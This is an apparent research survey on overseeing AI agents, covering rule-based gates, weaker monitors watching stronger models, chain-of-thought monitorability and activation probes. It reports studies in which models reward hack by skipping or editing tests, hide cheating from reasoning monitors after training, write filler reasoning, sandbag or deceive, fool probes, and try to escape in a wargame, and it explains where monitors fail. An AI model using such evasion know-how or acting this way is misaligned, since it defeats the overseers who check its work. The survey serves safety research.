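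These complete translations don't show that rules can express all harm. Researchers had already identified the 607 policies as enforceable by an operating system, and the 823 rules had also passed a test of scope. *NOMOS* (2026) has a similar limitation, because it counts only violations of the clauses that the researchers had encoded. By that measure, its gates, which a language model writes from policy documents, cut violations from 66.3% to 2.6% of the relevant calls in one domain and from 30.8% to 6.9% in another.

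Some harm can't be written as rules about actions, and to catch it a monitor has to interpret what agents write. *MAS-Guard* (2026) reports that many attacks between agents use permitted routes and valid formats, so fixed checks don't stop them. On one benchmark, 23.8% of attacks succeeded against a detector of known attack patterns. Adding a check on the meaning of messages reduced that to 12.0%. The added check depended on a policy stating who may receive what, and it sometimes blocked acceptable messages.

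### Sorting the harms

The table sorts some examples by what a host program could do about them without judging meaning during the run.

| Can a rule express it? | Harm | Possible rule | What the rule misses or blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Paying one recipient more than the daily cap | Keep a running total | Smaller harmful payments |
| Yes | Sending messages after the user revokes access | Check a flag | Nothing, if the flag is correct |
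| Yes | Uploading a confidential file | Make labels follow the data | Files that nobody labelled |
| Yes | Acting on an impossible engine estimate | Compare it with the engine's history | Gradual changes |
| Only by over-blocking | Paying a fraudster who poses as a new supplier | Refuse payees who are not in the records | Blocks first payments to real suppliers |
| Only by over-blocking | Revealing personal data in an email | Allow only sentences from public brochures | Blocks almost all original writing |
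| Only by over-blocking, for now | Leaking data through a database that the gate cannot trace | Ban database connections | Blocks much ordinary software work |
| No | Giving misleading medical or financial advice | None | |
| No | Producing subtly wrong research | None | |
| No | Hiding a fault in code that the agent may edit | None | |

A rule that blocks too much can still leave the agent some useful work. For example, an assistant that can pay only existing suppliers can handle most of a company's bills. But for the last three harms, the harmful action is the same kind of action as the job, so a rule that reliably stopped an agent from giving bad advice would stop it from giving any advice.

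The share of harm that rules about actions can cover depends on what the agent is for. Most of the serious harm a payments assistant can do involves money leaving an account, which rules can limit. A research assistant with no access to money or private files can do harm mainly by giving wrong information.

### Measuring the proportions in real use

Benchmarks cannot show what proportion of harms can be written as rules about actions, because their designers chose which harms to include. A better measurement would start with a random sample of runs from agents in ordinary use. Experts would examine each run and, some weeks later, its consequences. Incident reports would be a poor substitute, because people notice a deleted database much sooner than a wrong conclusion in a research report.

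A separate team would write the rules beforehand from the company's policies, without access to the sample. The main result would be the share of harmful runs that the rules block at a fixed false-block rate, such as 1%. The researchers should also weight each harmful run by the damage it does, since one theft may do more harm than a hundred bad emails.

The logs would need more detail than current benchmarks record. Kekatos and colleagues list 12 fields for each event, including the time, any approval, the source of the data, and the system's state before and after the action. None of the three attack collections they studied records real times or structured changes of state.

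The sample would also have to be large. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, experts would need to examine about 100,000 runs to find 100 harmful ones. Even then, if the rules missed 25 of those 100, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 34%.

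## How weaker monitors fare against stronger models

Rules about actions cannot catch some harms, such as a fault hidden in code that the agent is allowed to edit, so a monitor has to interpret what the agent wrote. People who think the monitor must match the model's capabilities expect such a monitor to miss more as the capability gap grows. The gap can grow because the monitor is weaker or because the model is stronger, but most experiments change only the monitor. These experiments can show whether a better monitor catches more, but a company that keeps its monitor and switches to a new model every few months also needs to know how each new model changes the miss rate.

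### Stronger models make subtler mistakes

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models as both solvers and judges. Fourteen were open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training), and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The models answered 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then judged answers from all 15, including its own, without access to the correct solutions.

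As the answering model got stronger, the judges missed many more of its wrong answers but rejected only slightly fewer of its correct ones. On easy problems, the judge's ability made little difference. On problems of medium difficulty, accuracy rose steadily with the judge's ability, and on hard ones ability helped only above a threshold. When the answers came from strong models, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful as a filter than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither filtered out enough wrong answers to matter.

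These results partly support the case for a monitor as capable as the model it monitors. The miss rate rose as the answering model improved, but a stronger judge didn't reliably lower it.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) had a similar result with newer models and harder mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own and one another's solutions step by step. All three found errors more easily in the solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest model. Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify the errors of the two stronger models. But it marked nearly every step as correct, whichever model wrote it, so part of its failure may come from a lenient threshold.

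In both studies, the mistakes were unintentional and the problems had definite answers. A model that deliberately hides something might be harder to catch, and a misleading email can't be checked against a definite correct answer.

### Success as a function of the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, proposed a formula for how a monitor's success depends on the capabilities of both sides. They treat monitoring as a game between a guard and an attacker, and they borrow the Elo rating system from chess. If the guard's rating at the game is G and the attacker's is H, the guard wins with probability

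1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the guard a 50% chance, and a guard rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues compared each model's ratings as a guard and as an attacker with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They assume that skill at a game stays flat while a model is too weak to play it, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off when the model plays as well as the game allows. Models roughly followed this pattern in a simple game of counting to 21.

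The slopes of these lines matter as much as the gap in general ability. Suppose that guards gain one point of skill for every point of general ability, attackers gain half a point, and the two are equally skilled at a general rating of 1,000. A guard rated 1,000 is then 200 points less skilled than an attacker rated 1,400 and wins 24% of the time. If both general ratings rise by 400 points, the gap between them stays the same, but the guard and attacker are now equally skilled and the guard wins half the time. If the slopes were swapped, the same improvement would cut the guard's chance of winning from 9% to 3%.

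Engels and colleagues measured the slopes in four games, varying both the guard and the attacker. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify the player who is secretly working against them. In the debate game, a judge chooses between two debaters. In the code game, which follows earlier work by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, the attacker hides a fault in a program and the guard reviews it. In the wargame, a role-play, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company.

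| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Helps both sides, guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Helps the judge, hardly affects the debaters | 51.7% |
| Hidden faults in code | Helps both sides, attackers more | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Helps the guard, hardly affects the attacker | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is barely better than a coin toss. All four figures are calculated from the fitted lines and allow for a chain of guards, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every link has to succeed. The calculation uses the number of links that gives the best odds, so a single guard would do no better by the same calculation.

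The 10.0% figure for the code game is less discouraging than it looks. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their faults worked as intended, but their working faults were no more likely to fool the guard than those of weaker attackers. Even the strongest attackers did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest guards.

The lines are a poor basis for forecasting how often a monitor will fail in real use, because researchers told the models to misbehave, the games are much simpler than office work, and votes on a website are a rough measure of ability. But the experiment does show that some ways of organising oversight work far better than others for weak monitors.

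### Changing only the monitor

Ray tested 23 monitors on short instructions without context. Their AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858 and did not rise steadily with size. He compared Gemma-2-9B, which scored 0.813, with each of the other 22 and found none demonstrably better. Llama-3.1-8B appeared to be worse, but only one of his two corrections for multiple comparisons supports this.

These results don't show that size doesn't matter. With 132 instructions, a typical comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.10, and Ray estimates that detecting a difference of 0.05 would take roughly 270 to 2,000 instructions. He also could not show that any two monitors were equally good. The capability gap didn't vary, because the instructions came from a benchmark and there was no model to monitor.

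Some of the instructions also lacked information a monitor needed, such as whether an order to make a payment came from the user or an attacker.

*No One Monitor Fits All*, a 2026 workshop paper, compared five monitor models and five monitoring strategies on two types of agent task. GPT-5 needed only direct monitoring, in which the model judges the agent's run by itself. GPT-4o gained 0.31 AUC from blind debate, in which other models argue about the run and the judge reads only their arguments. Weaker models such as GPT-4o-mini gained less from every strategy.

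The weakest monitors benefited least, which counts against the hope that a clever procedure can make up for a weak monitor. But the comparison did not separately vary the capability gap between monitor and agent, so it can't show whether GPT-4o-mini was too weak to judge these runs at all or only too weak relative to the agent.

More context sometimes made the monitors worse. On tasks where an agent might game the measure of its success, its reasoning could mislead the monitor. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* also reports that monitors often do better with less information. In *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, Kale, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a better way of organising long transcripts let weaker monitors oversee stronger agents.

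Other comparisons find little advantage for more capable monitors. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* used 50 harmful tasks split into steps that look harmless individually. The best monitors judged the intention correctly 86% of the time, but more capable models were not naturally better at it. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found no significant difference between GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as monitors. Those three models are close in ability, so the result is little evidence of how a much weaker monitor would perform.

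Many such comparisons are hard to interpret because the monitors have different false-block rates. An informal experiment on the forum LessWrong, *can weak ai watch strong ai*, tested several monitors on runs by one agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Llama 3.3 70B caught 4 of the 8 harmful runs but also raised false alarms on 5 of the 12 clean ones. Llama 3.1 8B caught 1 harmful run and raised no false alarms. Qwen3.6 27B, which is newer and smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, caught 6 harmful runs with no false alarms.

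Some of the alarms first counted as false turned out to be correct. The agent had rewritten the tests for its own code, and the experimenter had not thought to count that as misbehaviour. Twenty runs are too few to rank the monitors.

### A threshold for one skill

Ray's test of whether a monitor can use the source of an instruction showed a much clearer difference between models. He made 123 pairs of cases from AgentDojo tasks. Both cases in a pair had the same action and identically worded instructions, but one instruction came from the user and the other from untrusted text that a tool had returned. The monitor was right if it gave the untrusted case a higher suspicion score, and a tie counted as half.

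| Monitor's parameters | Right | Tied | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 123 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 billion | 15 | 108 | 0 | 0.561 |
| 7 billion | 116 | 6 | 1 | 0.967 |

The smallest model always ignored the source of an instruction, the middle one nearly always did, and the largest almost never did. This looks like a threshold for a specific skill. A monitor needs to identify where an instruction came from and apply the rule that only the user may give orders. That task doesn't necessarily get harder when a more capable model proposes the action. If most monitoring depended on skills of this kind, a company could choose a monitor that was good enough and keep using it as the agents improved.

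Three models are too few to establish that, though. The apparent jump could be a steep but smooth rise, and a 3-billion-parameter model with different training might pass. Ray also built the pairs to differ only in their source, whereas a real trace contains thousands of other details, and he says the test does not estimate accuracy on natural traces. He did not vary the watched model, so the idea that the threshold would stay the same with a different one is an inference from the task.

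The threshold probably depends on the skill as well. On another set of 60 tool calls, Ray's monitors with 0.5, 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters had AUCs of 0.53, 0.92, 0.98 and 0.998. Most of the improvement came between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters.

A monitor may also have a skill and fail to use it. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested nine models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on a service that stores personal data for several customers. A leak occurs when the service gives one customer another customer's data. Xu measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean answers allowed, so guessing scores 50%.

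Some of these leaks are invisible. If a customer asks for a blood type and the service returns somebody else's, the answer looks like any other blood type. Xu proves that the balanced accuracy of a monitor that reads only one answer can be at most

1/2 + TV/2,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different leaks and clean answers look. It is 0 if they look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. In Xu's main test, TV equals the share of leaks that contain the wrong kind of value, such as "your delivery address is O+". If half the leaks are of that kind, no monitor can exceed 75%, however capable it is.

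When every leak put the wrong kind of value in a field, a 20-line check scored 100%, while the nine language models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. Xu found no sign that more capable models did better, though a sample of nine could reveal only a large effect. Adding one sentence that asked whether the value was the right kind for the field raised the average of seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. These models evidently could recognise that O+, a blood type, isn't an address, but they usually didn't check unless asked. The remaining 16-point gap to a perfect score may still reflect a lack of ability.

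For the invisible leaks, the host program has to supply more information. It can run the same request again with the other customer's data changed and compare the answers. With both answers and an explicit rule for comparing them, the models averaged 90.0%. When Xu told them to imagine the second answer instead, they scored 50.4%. Running a request twice is practical for a database query, but a host program can't do it with a real payment.

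### Mistakes that monitors share

Matching the monitor to the model, or adding more monitors, helps less if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of violations. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same violation only 1% of the time. In general, if each has miss rate m and the correlation between their misses is r, both miss with probability

m² + r·m(1 − m).

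For a correlation of 0.5 this is 5.5%, so the second monitor removes less than half of the misses.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. This weakens the case for using a monitor as capable as the agent, because a monitor prone to the same errors as the agent will miss them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each judge's own answers as the answer key for grading other models. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because the judge and the model had often given the same wrong answer. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer wrong. A weak monitor that works this way would block good work from a strong model as well as miss its errors.

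Using a monitor from a different company may not reduce shared errors much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judge which of two responses is better, their errors are about as correlated across providers as within one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge, and upgrading to each vendor's higher tier didn't remove them. The disagreement with *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* over providers may come from the tasks, because questions with one right answer and choices between two responses can expose different mistakes.

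In an early version of Xu's test, the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be put in order, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding anything. Two leading language models had independently said that nobody could identify the leaks from a single answer, a shared blind spot that Xu discovered by accident. Correcting the flaw overturned three of Xu's findings. Ray suspects something similar in his own data, where monitors from seven vendors agreed with each other more than with the labels, but he can't tell whether the monitors share a blind spot or the labels fit his question poorly.

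Using the same model as agent and monitor also risks lenient judgments. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judge an action more leniently when it appears in the conversation as their own earlier turn. Telling a model that the action was its own did not have this effect by itself. To reduce the risk, a host program should present the action in a new conversation, as if a user had submitted it for review.

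### An experiment that varies the gap

A better experiment would use five successive generations of one developer's models, each as both agent and monitor, and test all 25 pairings on the same tasks. Some runs would be ordinary, and in others the agent would also have a harmful aim that no simple rule about actions could block. Adding a few monitors from another developer would show how much shared errors matter.

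Every monitor would need the same false-block rate, for example 1%. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) already compares judges this way, at thresholds meant to give 5% false alarms. The researchers should test each monitor at two thresholds. Setting the threshold on ordinary runs by the agent under test gives a fair comparison. Keeping the threshold from the previous generation of agent shows what happens when a company upgrades its model without changing the monitor.

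Weaker agents will often fail at the harmful task, so the researchers should report misses separately for runs in which the agent succeeded. Otherwise a rise in successful attacks could look like a fall in the monitor's accuracy, as in the code game. People would have to check the labels, because language models might share the monitors' mistakes. Distinguishing a miss rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 harmful runs for each pairing, or 5,000 in total.

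If a monitor needs only a certain level of skill, every monitor above some generation should have a low miss rate against all five agents. If the miss rate depends on the gap in skill between agent and monitor, it should stay about the same when both advance together and rise when only the agent does. The miss rate might also rise with each new agent even when the monitor is from the same generation as the agent. Matching the model's capabilities would then not be enough either.

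## Whether a model's reasoning and internal states can be read

A weak monitor could understand a language model's actions better by reading the model's reasoning, just as a club chess player who can't see why a champion gave up a knight might understand it from the champion's notes. The chain of thought contains the reasoning the model wrote out, and the activations contain what it computed along the way, written or not. If a monitor can read either, it may not have to work out the model's purpose from its actions alone, and the capability gap would matter less.

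Companies that rent a model usually get at most a summary of its reasoning and none of its activations. As a result, much of the evidence on the strongest models comes from the companies that developed them.

### Why a plan is easier to judge than an action

Suppose a coding agent adds a line that makes the test program exit early. A monitor that reads only this edit needs enough knowledge of the test program to detect that most of the tests will never run, and it has to rule out an innocent reason. If the agent's reasoning includes "let me try to skip some of the unit tests", the monitor only has to interpret that sentence. The reasoning also comes before the edit, so a gate still has time to block the edit.

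*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, explains why a model might write such a plan down. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding successful answers, which strengthens whatever reasoning tends to come before them. The models have already learned from human text, so the reasoning that helps is likely to be in ordinary language. Writing that it will skip the tests can also make a model more likely to skip them.

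This explanation applies best to complicated misbehaviour. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token, so it probably needs written notes to carry out a long sabotage plan, though it can claim that a broken tool worked without them.

### A weaker model reads a stronger model's reasoning

In an experiment OpenAI published in March 2025, Baker and colleagues monitored the company's most advanced model at the time while it was in training. The model had to add features to programs so that all the tests passed. It found two ways to cheat that worked on nearly every task: ending the program before all the tests had run, and raising an error that made the test program skip tests.

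The monitor was GPT-4o, which is much weaker at programming than the agent, and it was given a simple instruction to look for cheating. It judged the same runs with and without access to the agent's reasoning.

| Way of cheating | Caught from actions and outputs | Caught with the reasoning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the program early | 40% | 93% |
| Skipping tests | 80% | 97% |
| Both | 60% | 95% |

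Reading the agent's reasoning as well as its actions cut GPT-4o's miss rate from 40% to 5%, without any change in the monitor's ability. It didn't make the alarms more precise: about 81% of flagged runs contained one of these two hacks when GPT-4o read only actions, and 77% did when it also read the reasoning. In some of the other flagged runs, the agent cheated in other ways, so those alarms were correct too.

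A simple text search could find both hacks, and the researchers used such a search to establish the correct answers, but they had to know about the hacks before they could write it. GPT-4o flagged the test-skipping hack before the researchers noticed it. It also found cheating that worked only on particular tasks, such as copying the expected answers out of the test files. GPT-4o-mini, an even weaker model, caught some of the cheating but much less than GPT-4o did.

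This is strong evidence that a monitor can be useful even when it is much less capable than the model it monitors. However, the agent had no incentive to hide its plans, and nobody knows how many hacks both GPT-4o and the researchers missed.

### When training penalises the plan

If a monitor can detect bad plans, a developer may be tempted to train the model not to have them. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced agent on similar coding tasks. The agent could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade it. The researchers counted a run as cheating if the program passed all the tests with the agent's edits but failed without those edits.

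With ordinary training, the agent cheated more and more often and wrote openly about it. By halfway through training, GPT-4o caught almost all the cheating by reading only the agent's reasoning. The researchers then trained another copy that was rewarded only if the tests passed and GPT-4o flagged no cheating. This agent solved more tasks honestly and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and GPT-4o caught almost none of it. In one example, the agent wrote plausibly about which files to check and then changed a test so that it would always pass.

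GPT-4o would probably have noticed such a crude edit if it had also read the actions. More complicated cheating may be harder to carry out without writing about it. So although the experiment shows that training can remove evidence of cheating faster than it removes the cheating, it doesn't show that a model can hide any plan from any monitor.

Baker and colleagues also used GPT-4o to reject flagged solutions and let the agent try again, up to 32 times. The share of accepted solutions that cheated stayed low for the agent with ordinary training, because that training hadn't taught it to get past GPT-4o. But midway through training, that agent often used up all 32 attempts without producing a solution that GPT-4o accepted.

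Developers have reasons to train a model to change how it writes its reasoning, even when they don't mean to hide anything. Shorter reasoning takes less compute, and reasoning that customers will read has to be polite. Even using a monitor's alarms to decide which bugs to fix in the training tasks might favour cheating that the monitor misses, though Baker and colleagues found no evidence of this.

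In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". The group includes Bengio, Irving and several of the researchers behind the OpenAI experiment. They accept that monitoring a model's reasoning will miss some misbehaviour, and recommend using such monitoring alongside other safety methods. They also want developers to consider how each decision about a model will affect whether monitors can read its reasoning.

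### What monitorability means

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a given property of the model's actions, such as whether they are harmful. It depends on both the model and the monitor. For example, if a model reasons clearly in French, a bilingual monitor could read the reasoning easily, but a monitor that can't process French would get no information from it.

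With m for the miss rate and f for the false-block rate, their measure is

(1 − m)(1 − f).

A monitor that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25 on this measure, and one that flags everything scores zero. Unlike plain accuracy, the measure doesn't change when violations become more common, so researchers can compare models that misbehave at different rates. But a monitor with a high score may still be impractical as a gate. One that misses 10% of violations and blocks 1% of acceptable actions scores 0.89, but if violations are rare, most of the actions it blocks will be acceptable.

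Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, ask how much the reasoning could help even a perfect monitor. They call the prompt X, the reasoning Z, the output O and the property of interest Y. The possible gain, δ, is the accuracy of the best monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning, minus the accuracy of the best monitor that reads only the prompt. They prove that

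0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

The mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the property for someone who already knows the prompt. If it is zero, the reasoning can't help. If it is 0.02 in natural-logarithm units, the gain is at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points.

Reasoning can also reveal a lot about the output without showing whether it has the property being monitored. An assistant might plan the length and greeting of an email without considering whether the email reveals a customer's illness. Anwar and colleagues therefore conclude that a link between reasoning and output is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring the reasoning.

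A real monitor does worse than the best possible one for two reasons. It may misjudge what the model will do given the reasoning, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap. The monitor that can't read French has this problem. It may also fail to recognise the property in the output, which they call elicitation error, as when the monitors in Xu's test needed a reminder before they noticed that a blood type isn't an address.

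Using a copy of the model as its monitor removes the information gap. This gives the copy an advantage if the model reasons in a private code, although the copy may share the model's blind spots. Anwar and colleagues think elicitation error matters more for current models, which have little ability to reason in such a code.

Under their definitions, Y depends only on the prompt and the output, so a perfect monitor that had both would gain nothing from the reasoning. The reasoning is useful to a monitor that can't fully judge the output, such as one weaker than the model.

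They are also more optimistic than Korbak and colleagues about fragility. They found that reasoning can become misleading even when training puts no pressure on it, but they tested a remedy, an extra reward for reasoning that makes the output more predictable. In one test, a small model could earn its reward by answering any mathematics problem with a negative number. Under pressure from a monitor, it learned to write convincing reasoning and then give a negative number anyway. The extra reward reduced this behaviour, but it is not known whether it would work on a much larger model.

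### Whether a weaker model can follow the steps

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how useful a strong model's reasoning is to a weak one. They collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They cut the reasoning off at various points and asked two small models, with about 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, to finish each problem from there. Reasoning scored well if it helped the small models reach the right answer from many different points.

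More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models but ranked 11th for helpfulness. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, and the least helpful model ranked only seventh for accuracy. The correlation between the 12 models' overall ranks for accuracy and helpfulness is only about −0.17. A highly capable model can evidently still write reasoning that a much weaker model can use.

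The researchers also asked small models to judge whether a piece of reasoning led to a wrong answer. In mathematics, when the small models flagged an error, they were right much more often for models with helpful reasoning. On problems that most of the 12 models got wrong, the small models' average F1 score was 0.80 when monitoring Kimi-K2-Thinking and 0.47 when monitoring GPT-OSS-120B. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct.

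For logic puzzles with planted errors, helpful reasoning made the monitors' alarms more reliable but didn't help them catch more errors. For science questions, the benefit disappeared once the researchers accounted for the length of the reasoning. They suggest that a small model can follow a calculation but can't check a scientific fact it doesn't know. A host program that relies on a weak monitor would have the same problem if an agent's argument depended on a false claim about tax law. The experiment also concerned honest mistakes, and reasoning that helps a reader finish a problem may not reveal a harmful purpose.

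*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) followed two small models through training and found a "weak and variable relationship" between capability and monitorability. As capability increased, monitorability in mathematics rose in one model and tended to fall in the other. The choice of training data made a clearer difference. After general training, a further stage on following instructions raised the peak monitorability score from 0.54 to 0.64 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.57 in the other.

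The study's main monitor had 32 billion parameters, and the models it monitored had 1.5 billion and 4 billion. The study is therefore evidence about how training changes what a model writes, but not about whether a weaker model can monitor a stronger one.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

In work OpenAI published in December 2025, Guan and colleagues built 13 evaluations of three types. Some add a hint to the prompt and test whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. Others use problems with only a few known solutions and test whether the monitor can find one of them in the reasoning. The rest use behaviour that researchers can label afterwards, such as passing the tests on a coding task that is impossible without cheating.

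The monitor was usually GPT-5 Thinking. It did much better when it saw only the reasoning than when it saw only the actions and final answers, and it generally did best with all three. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor, so a developer can make monitoring easier by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. This gives similar performance but uses more computing power. Giving a weak monitor more computing time helped it monitor a strong agent, and helped more if it could read the agent's reasoning.

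The clearest failures came from tasks in which the model's tools didn't work and it could lie about having finished. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a model for making its reasoning uninformative. It wrote much less, and some of its reasoning consisted of single filler words such as "Weasel", from which even a more capable monitor can't recover a plan.

They found no lasting decline in monitorability during the training of two leading models, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that this later model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), monitors did worse with Astra's reasoning at most reasoning lengths, and also when they had both its reasoning and its actions. They did better with its actions alone.

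OpenAI's analysis attributes most of the decline to Astra writing shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none. On several tasks, the difference between the two models largely disappeared when the reasoning was long. A capability gap could explain part of the decline, because Sol monitored both models and was as capable as the other model but less capable than Astra. However, a monitor as capable as Astra would recover little of the evidence if it is missing from Astra's reasoning.

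Some of the decline remained when the reasoning was longer. In one medical test, a patient's guess at the diagnosis influenced Astra's answer, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent explanation. On impossible coding tasks, the difference between Astra and Sol largely disappeared when the reasoning was long, but Astra did worse when both models' reasoning was short. OpenAI attributes this mostly to where the monitor drew the line between suspicious and acceptable reasoning. Astra also tended to describe a trick as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rules.

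The improvement from actions alone is only partly reassuring. In some tests, Astra's answers admitted more openly to using a hint. But in another, both models covertly leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully.

Astra can also shape its reasoning on request much better than Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave the models instructions such as to alternate capital and small letters, or to think about something other than the question. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. This result considerably weakens the reassurance offered by OpenAI's earlier paper, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

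Astra sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI told it to, but OpenAI found no evidence that it could hide reasoning it needed for a task. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. A model can become better behaved even as it becomes harder to check, but if it is harder to check, people have weaker grounds for believing that it behaves well.

Future designs may leave less text to read. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can pass its internal states through the same layers several times before producing the next token. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the method until the reasoning steps became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on keeping reasoning readable.

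### Reading the activations

If a model stops writing its reasoning down, a monitor can still look at the numbers inside it. At each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Call this list h. The simplest activation probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b).

The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight from the list w, then adds up the results and a constant b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose h is (2, −1, 0.5), w is (1.5, −0.5, 2) and b is −3. The total is 3 + 0.5 + 1 − 3 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe gives an 82% probability that the condition holds.

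Researchers record activations from cases they have labelled, such as honest and dishonest answers, and fit w and b so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. A probe on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, has 8,193 numbers to learn, or about one for every 8.5 million parameters in the model.

A probe this small can't interpret an email itself, so it can work only if the model has already computed the relevant information and stored it in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. For example, a model that writes an email about the man who runs the bakery may represent internally that the message concerns somebody's health. The probe then needs only the right weights for that feature. If the model doesn't represent that the message is sensitive, or does so in a form that a weighted sum can't pick out, the probe will miss it.

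This makes probes the strongest example of a monitor far less capable than the model. A more capable model might be easier to probe for some conditions, because it would compute them more accurately. Ball and colleagues' impossibility results cover only filters without access to the model's internal workings, so they don't rule out monitoring with probes.

### How well probes have worked

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared, such as a particular year in the prompt. The researchers fitted the probes to general questions, including whether the model was doing something dangerous, each paired with the answers yes and no. The probes predicted the misbehaviour with an AUC above 0.99 without examples of the trigger. But training a model to switch its behaviour may make the switch unusually easy to find inside it.

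Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, used more varied cases in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained probes on simple honest and deceptive answers by Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on other situations, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a safety test. The AUCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers. The researchers still considered this performance too weak for a robust defence.

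Developers also use probes to detect users' requests for dangerous help. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) found that probes trained on short texts could fail on long ones. Averaging over thousands of tokens can hide a few dangerous sentences, so the researchers designed probes that respond more strongly to the most suspicious parts. They also had to train the probes on more varied conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that combines probes with separate language models and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Results on dangerous requests don't show how well a probe would detect an agent pursuing a harmful aim of its own.

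Like written reasoning, activations can mislead a monitor. In 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model comply with harmful requests while its activations looked harmless. In one case, a monitor that had caught every harmful request caught none, and the model still complied 90% of the time. The search relied on access to the internal workings of both the model and the monitor, which an ordinary user doesn't have. On a harder task, writing database queries, disguising the activations made the model perform worse. Complex tasks may limit how much a model can hide in its activations, as they seem to do for written reasoning.

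### Knowing the answer and knowing what people would say

A more basic objection is that the labels may teach a probe the wrong thing. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what will happen there. People watch the vault through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The system's internal states may show that the diamond is gone, but the people watching believe it is still there.

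Suppose they train a reporter, a program that reads the system's internal state and answers the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" They use examples in which they are sure of the answer. A reporter that translates the system's knowledge would get all of them right, but so would one that works out what a person watching the camera would believe. The two disagree only when the camera deceives people. Nobody could label those cases correctly, so they aren't among the examples, and adding more examples of the same kind wouldn't help.

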